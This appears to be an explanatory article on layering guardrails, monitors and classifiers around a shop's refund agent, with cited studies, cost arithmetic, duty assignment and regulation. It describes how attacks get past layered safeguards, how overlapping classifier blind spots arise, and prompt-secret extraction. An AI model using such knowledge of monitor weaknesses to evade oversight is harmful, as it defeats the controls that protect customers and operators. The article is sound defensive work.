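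The share of attacks that gets past two classifiers is the first one's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second also misses. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% get past both (10% × 10%). If each still misses 10% when tested alone but the second catches only half of what the first misses, 5% get past both (10% × 50%), or 50 of every 1,000 malicious calls instead of 10. Vendors usually publish the accuracy of their own product, so a buyer can't work out from those figures how much two products' misses overlap.

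### How much guardrails overlap

Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) measured the overlap between controls on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a guardrail should have blocked. Yang compared 174 fixed rules, which search an action's text for suspicious patterns, with language models that judged the same actions. Two of these models, both from Anthropic, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Used together, they still missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The second model therefore caught only about half of what the first let through.

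The fixed rules were less accurate than either model, with a miss rate of 13.4%. But the rules and one of the models together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two Anthropic models, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so together they protected as well as 1.3 independent layers. The rules combined with one model were equivalent to about 2.1 layers. Using a second model from another company hardly helped. An OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model together were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.38 layers, depending on how one counts requests for human review.

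Improving one layer's score may also add nothing to the system's overall protection. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate for dangerous actions fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for review as misses. But the new rules caught no action that any group of three models had let through.

These results support combining a rule with a model, but they don't show that the two fail independently against a determined attacker. Nobody adapted the dangerous actions to get past the controls, and someone who knew the rules could avoid the patterns they match. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set covering cloud services, identity and software delivery, which they weren't written for. On a collection of risky commands from another team, every layer missed most cases, and the failures of paired rules and models were about midway between complete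 overlap and independence. Yang developed the rule system, and the three main sets of actions came from the same project.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did attack the assembled controls. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older and fairly small chat model, and had software search for ways past each arrangement. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses, did nearly all the work:

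| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| The classifier model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that going from one safeguard to seven made at most a small difference to successful attacks and more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts. They also tested four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

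The separate tests underestimated how many harmless prompts the combined safeguards would refuse. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled system refused those 60 and another 23, because some safeguards change the model's instructions or the way it generates a reply. The prompts were harmless counterparts of harmful requests, so ordinary customers would probably see fewer refusals. These safeguards protected a chat model and did not check tool calls, but the shop faces the same problem if it tests each product alone and assumes the results will predict how the products behave together.

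Layering sometimes helps a great deal. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on attempts to extract secrets from a model's instructions. On a severity scale where 1 means full disclosure, defences that relied on the model's cooperation each allowed an attack that scored at least 0.9. When several of them ran together, the worst of 5,000 attacks scored 0.10, so some information still leaked. The study also found an ordinary filter on the model's output far more reliable than any model's own resistance. That finding agrees with Yang's result that a different kind of control adds more than another of the same kind.

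### Delay, disagreement and repeated alerts

A control that calls a language model also makes the customer wait. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) takes 0.6 seconds per tool call and adds about 2.5 seconds to an average task, or 7% of the total time. If the shop ran three such guards one after another on each tool call (the order lookup, the refund and the email), the nine checks would add 5.4 seconds. Running the three guards at the same time on each call would cut this to about 1.8 seconds, but the shop would still pay for all nine checks.

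Controls that check smaller steps can be much slower and more expensive. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that checks coding agents' operating-system requests and calls a model an average of 7.8 times per task. It raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. A similar system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task and more than quadrupled the running time.

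*Agent-Sentry* (2026) avoids most of the delay by running fixed checks first, which take less than a hundredth of a second per task. It sends only 3.1% of decisions to a model, which takes 1.2 seconds per verdict. The average delay is 0.073 seconds per task, compared with 2.4 seconds if the model judged everything. But the model can't correct the fixed checks when they wrongly clear a call, so the shop shouldn't expect this arrangement to catch as much as two controls that both check every call.

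Two controls can also give conflicting results. For example, the gateway's policy might allow the $18 refund for the mug while a classifier flags it. If the strictest result always applies, the gateway holds the refund until an employee approves it. But when the gateway then sends the call on, the classifier flags it again and the refund is held again. To prevent this, the approval has to be attached to that one call, and the classifier has to accept it.

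Any change to an action should come before the final check. If the gateway replaces an email's recipient after a classifier has approved the message, the email that goes out is different from the one the classifier checked. The shop could sensibly treat a refusal under a fixed rule as final and use a classifier's flag only to hold the action for approval. Calls on which the rule and the classifier disagree also make good test cases, because at least one of the two is probably wrong.

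One false refund may set off alerts from the classifier, the runtime monitor and the payment provider's fraud system. If 40 suspicious refunds a week each produce three alerts, reading them all at five minutes per alert takes ten hours. Reading one combined alert per refund would take three hours and 20 minutes. The shop can combine alerts that share a trace identifier, as long as the combined alert lists which controls raised an alert and which did not. Otherwise, a broken monitor may go unnoticed because the other two controls still raise alerts.

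### When a second control is worth its cost

Whether to add a classifier depends mainly on how much loss it could prevent. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, 20 of which are false claims for $60 each. The first classifier misses two, which costs the shop $120. A second classifier that catches half of those misses saves $60 a month but turns away up to 100 more honest customers, so it clearly isn't worth adding.

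Suppose the shop expects one attempt a year to make the agent email the customer database to a stranger, and a successful attempt would cost $200,000. With a classifier that misses 10% of such attempts, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. Adding a second classifier that holds 100 legitimate emails a month for review, at $5 each, costs $6,000 a year. This is worthwhile if the second classifier catches half of the attempts the first one misses, which saves $10,000 a year, but not if it catches only a quarter, which saves $5,000. The shop therefore has to measure, on its own agent, how much the two classifiers overlap.

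The shop should first look for a cheaper control of a different kind. A rule that allows email only to the address on the order would prevent this loss without another model call. A control in a different place can also check actions that the first one never receives, although in Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, a gateway covered no kinds of action that the harness's own checks missed.

Duplicate controls are also useful when one of them breaks. For example, the daily refund cap at the payment provider still limits refunds if the gateway crashes or an attacker takes it over. A second copy of the same gateway would keep the service running through a hardware fault, but if a rule were faulty, both copies would enforce it.

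### Duties that several teams assume someone else has

In Yang's tests, an OpenAI model flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those flags count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower rate applies only to an organisation where somebody reviews the flagged actions and can refuse them before they take effect.

At least six parties may be involved with the shop's agent. The model provider trains and updates the model. The agent builder, probably the shop's own developers, writes the instructions and connects the tools. A platform team runs the gateway and the servers and manages the credentials. Security operations watches for trouble, tool vendors such as the payment provider carry out the actions, and an outside tester occasionally attacks the agent. In a small shop, one person may do several of these jobs, which is fine if everyone knows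 who that person is.

Giving two teams the same duty can be as harmful as giving it to no one. Suppose the agent builder and the platform team can both edit the refund policy. The builder raises the approval threshold from $50 to $100 because the queue is too long. In the same week, the platform team removes the daily cap, believing an employee still reviews every refund over $50. Each change is reasonable on its own, but the agent can now issue any number of $100 refunds without review.

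More often, each party relies on another. The payment provider might add an option to send a refund to a new card and expect its customers to read the announcement. The platform team leaves reading announcements to the builder, who believes that last spring's outside test still covers the tool. Refunds then go to the wrong cards because the gateway's rule checks only the amounts.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies including ASD's ACSC, describes a similar hypothetical case. An organisation adds another company's scheduling component to a customer support agent. The organisation grants the component broad access at start-up without a thorough review, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked earlier. An attacker compromises the component, uses those permissions and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.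 A named person responsible for rechecking permissions after each addition might have stopped this at the start.

For the refund agent, the shop could assign the duties as follows. Owners probably leave the duties marked "yes" unassigned most often. This is a judgement based on published incidents, which are too few and too selective to support a count.

| Duty | Owner | Help the owner needs | Assumption that leaves a gap | Often unassigned? |
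|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Agent builder | Attacks by the outside tester, and a safe copy of the agent from the platform team | The model provider has already tested it | No |
| Retest after a change | Agent builder | Notice of changes from the model provider, tool vendors and platform team | The last test report still applies | Yes |
| Write policy | Head of customer service | Rules in the gateway's format from the platform team | The gateway's default rules cover refunds | No |
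| Approve exceptions | Customer service manager on duty | Evidence that the model did not write | Whoever maintains a rule can waive it | No |
| Watch alerts | Security operations | Records from the harness, gateway and tool vendors | The company that sold the monitor is watching it | No |
| Stop the agent | Security operations, through the person on call | A tested switch from the platform team, and a way to revoke the payment credential | Somebody more senior has to decide | Yes |
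| Notify those affected | Head of customer service, or the data protection officer if there is one | Facts from security operations and every supplier involved | The supplier whose system failed will do it | Yes |

Each duty has one owner, even when several parties do the work. The outside tester may run every test attack, but the builder decides whether the agent is ready and is accountable for that decision.

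Retesting is easy to miss because many changes start outside the shop. The shop can ask the payment provider for a contract that requires notice before the refund tool changes. If the provider refuses, the builder can compare the tool's description with a saved copy each day and repeat the tests if the description has changed. This would reveal a new argument, but not a change in the tool's behavior that leaves the description the same.

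Before an alert arrives, someone must already have the authority to stop the agent. At OpenAI in June 2026, responders traced unusual traffic to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it didn't need to stop. The shop's on-call employee should have written permission to suspend refunds without asking anyone. A different person should decide when refunds resume, so that one tired employee doesn't make both decisions.

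Notification fails when each company has only some of the facts. If the agent sends one customer's order details to another, the mail service records the address, the harness records the conversation and the order system records whose data it was. Security operations should combine these records, and the person responsible for notification should set a deadline for telling customers, even if the investigation hasn't finished.

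Some governments already require their own agencies to assign duties. Under the Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle* standard, agencies must assign responsibilities for agents and human accountability for the resulting decisions.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act assigns some of these duties by law. It distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, and deployers, which use a system in their work. Most of the relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and uses on a separate list, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III). The Act as adopted in 2024 divides the duties like this:

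| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before release against measures chosen in advance (Article 9) | No general duty to test, but must follow the provider's instructions for use (Article 26) |
| Logging | Build in automatic logging and normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Articles 12 and 19) | Normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
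| Monitoring | Collect and analyse evidence of how the system performs in use (Article 72) | Monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk (Article 26) |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning of the incident (Article 73) | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities (Article 26) |

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have moved their deadlines to 2027 and 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from an independent information service, gives the delay as 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, so a company preparing for the deadlines should work from the amended law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI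 Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the original text.

An agent that only refunds kettles and mugs is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the shop may never have these duties. An agent that decides which customers can buy on credit probably would. If the shop built one on a rented model and used it under its own name, the shop would be both provider and deployer, and it couldn't leave the testing to the model's developer. Article 25 of the Act would help the shop because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for many open-source components.

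The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. They must run adversarial tests and report serious incidents, but their tests don't replace the shop's own. If the agent leaks customer data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also applies, whether or not the agent is classed as high-risk. Under that regulation, the company responsible for the data must tell the people affected if the leak is likely to put them at high risk.

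The United States has so far concentrated on standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out plans to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. The announcement places no duties on companies, but NIST's work on identity could make ownership clearer. The shop can't trace a bad refund to the right supplier unless it can identify each component.

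The six cyber agencies are from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American civilian agency among them, announced their joint guidance on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also tell organisations to include agent security in their existing security work, so that the people already responsible for access and incidents are responsible for agents as well.

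By that standard, the shop's agent is a mixed case. An $18 refund is a small loss that can often be recovered, but an agent that can email anyone and has access to customers' orders is hard to call low-risk. Following the guidance would mean restricting the email tool before release.

The Australian agency ASD's ACSC (2026) summarises the guidance as a call for gradual deployment, strict privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists recommended measures that cover all three jobs, including regular red teaming, approval of high-impact actions and monitoring of tool use. These recommendations are not legally binding.

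The guidance also warns about accountability because agents can make it hard to tell what caused an action, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In another of the agencies' invented cases, an attacker uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. The shop's traces would help because they link each refund to the message behind it.

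### One supplier for all three jobs

Buying everything from one company looks like a simple answer to unclear ownership. OpenAI moved towards offering that when it agreed to buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose software attacks language models and agents to find weaknesses. In its 9 March announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it would build automated red teaming into Frontier, its platform for building and running agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) adds that Frontier is meant to give each agent appropriate guardrails and access to data.

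OpenAI did not disclose the price of its Promptfoo acquisition. Promptfoo had a reported value of $86 million after raising money in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. OpenAI says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools.

Under this plan, a customer could get the model, the limits on the agent and the tests of both from OpenAI. The plan also includes reports and records for tracking changes over time. The announcement doesn't describe a service that detects and contains problems in running agents, so runtime protection is less clearly part of the combined offering than testing and permissions are.

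The best argument for a single supplier is speed. If the tester finds that the agent will send a refund to a stranger's card, the same company can turn the recorded tool call into a gateway rule and an alert without converting formats or negotiating access to logs. If an attacker is taking $54 a day through that gap, closing it in two days instead of three weeks saves $1,026. The shop also has only one company to call, and that company can't blame another supplier's product for the failure.

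OpenAI can also use findings to retrain the model, as it did for its Atlas browser, whereas an independent tester can only report the problem and wait for a fix. A small company without security staff may be much safer with one supplier that does all three jobs reasonably well than with three excellent products that nobody has connected.

One objection is that the testers are judging their own employer's product. A poor result could reduce the company's sales, and the company chooses which attacks to try, how long to continue and what to publish. If the testers also built the gateway, even honest ones may overlook actions that its rules can't describe.

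Test length alone can change the result considerably. In the study of attempts to extract secrets, one defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds, while the worst leak went from minor to almost complete. A supplier could truthfully publish the first result, so the shop should ask how many rounds the testers ran and whether they changed their attacks after each failure.

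Another objection to using one supplier is that its controls may share blind spots. If the company uses the same collection of known attacks to test the agent, train the classifier and write the alerts, all three may miss an attack that isn't in the collection. But Yang's results suggest that buying two language-model judges from different companies doesn't solve this, because their errors overlap almost as much. The shop gains more from adding a different kind of control, such as a fixed limit, and one supplier can provide both kinds.

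Separate companies may also depend on the same tester, as Google, Anthropic and Meta did on Irregular. An outside tester therefore isn't necessarily independent enough to find something the supplier missed, which is what matters most to the shop.

If the gateway, the monitor and the agent platform share one supplier's login system, an outage or a stolen administrator account could disable all three. Promptfoo customers who use other companies' models have a different concern, because OpenAI, a competitor of their model provider, would own their testing tool. OpenAI promises to continue Promptfoo's open-source project, which would let outsiders inspect the public code and run their own tests with it.

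An organization with few security staff can reasonably buy the everyday work from one supplier, because ignored findings are a more likely problem for it than a biased test. But it should pay someone else to test the agent before release and after major changes, and the payment shouldn't depend on the result. That tester should choose the attacks, see the policies and report to the person in the organization who decides on release. Milliman, for example, ran its own tests of DeepKeep's firewall instead of leaving the testing to DeepKeep.

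The shop should also keep its own copy of the regression tests and traces, and set the daily refund cap in an account the supplier can't change.
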